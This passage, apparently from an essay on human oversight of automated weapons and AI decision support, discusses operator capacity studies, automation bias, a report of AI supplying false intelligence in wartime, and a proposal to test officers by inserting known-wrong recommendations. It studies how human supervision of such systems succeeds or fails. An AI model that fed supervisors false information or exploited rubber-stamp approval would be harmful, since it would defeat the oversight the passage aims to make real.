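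She and Stephanie Guerlain also measured how much one person can supervise, in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). They had 42 US Navy personnel each control 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, redirecting them in flight to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, performance fell significantly on three separate measures, as did operators' understanding of the situation. Performance also tended to fall once operators were busy more than about 70% of the time. A rule that one officer must supervise every weapon may therefore be realistic when there are few threats but fail during a saturation attack, which is one of the cases the directive exempts.

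Policy analysts have reached similar conclusions about AI that advises commanders. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that current oversight nominally meets the requirement for a human in the loop, but that automation bias, incentives and opaque systems undermine it. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a CNN report from September 2026 about false intelligence from AI during the war with Iran. Even a careful officer can make a bad decision based on false information.

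A military can find out whether its officers are really deciding, but not from their approval rate. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A careful officer rejects 35% of the wrong ones, in line with Skitka's students, and 2% of the right ones. That officer stops seven mistakes and approves about 97% of all recommendations. An officer who pays no attention and rejects the same number at random also approves about 97%, but stops only about half a mistake on average.

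To tell the two apart, trainers would have to insert recommendations they know to be wrong and count how many each officer rejects. Airport security services test screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to baggage scans. Trainers could then repeat the exercise with a minute to decide, then twenty seconds, then five. Once the time limit is short enough, the officer will reject wrong recommendations no more often than right ones, and the approval step will add only delay.

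For attacks faster than that, people have to decide earlier, when they choose the mode, the area to defend and when the machine's authority expires. Those choices need the same kind of test. For example, an exercise after White's death in 2003 could have checked whether every Patriot officer knew what "ready" would do in automatic mode.
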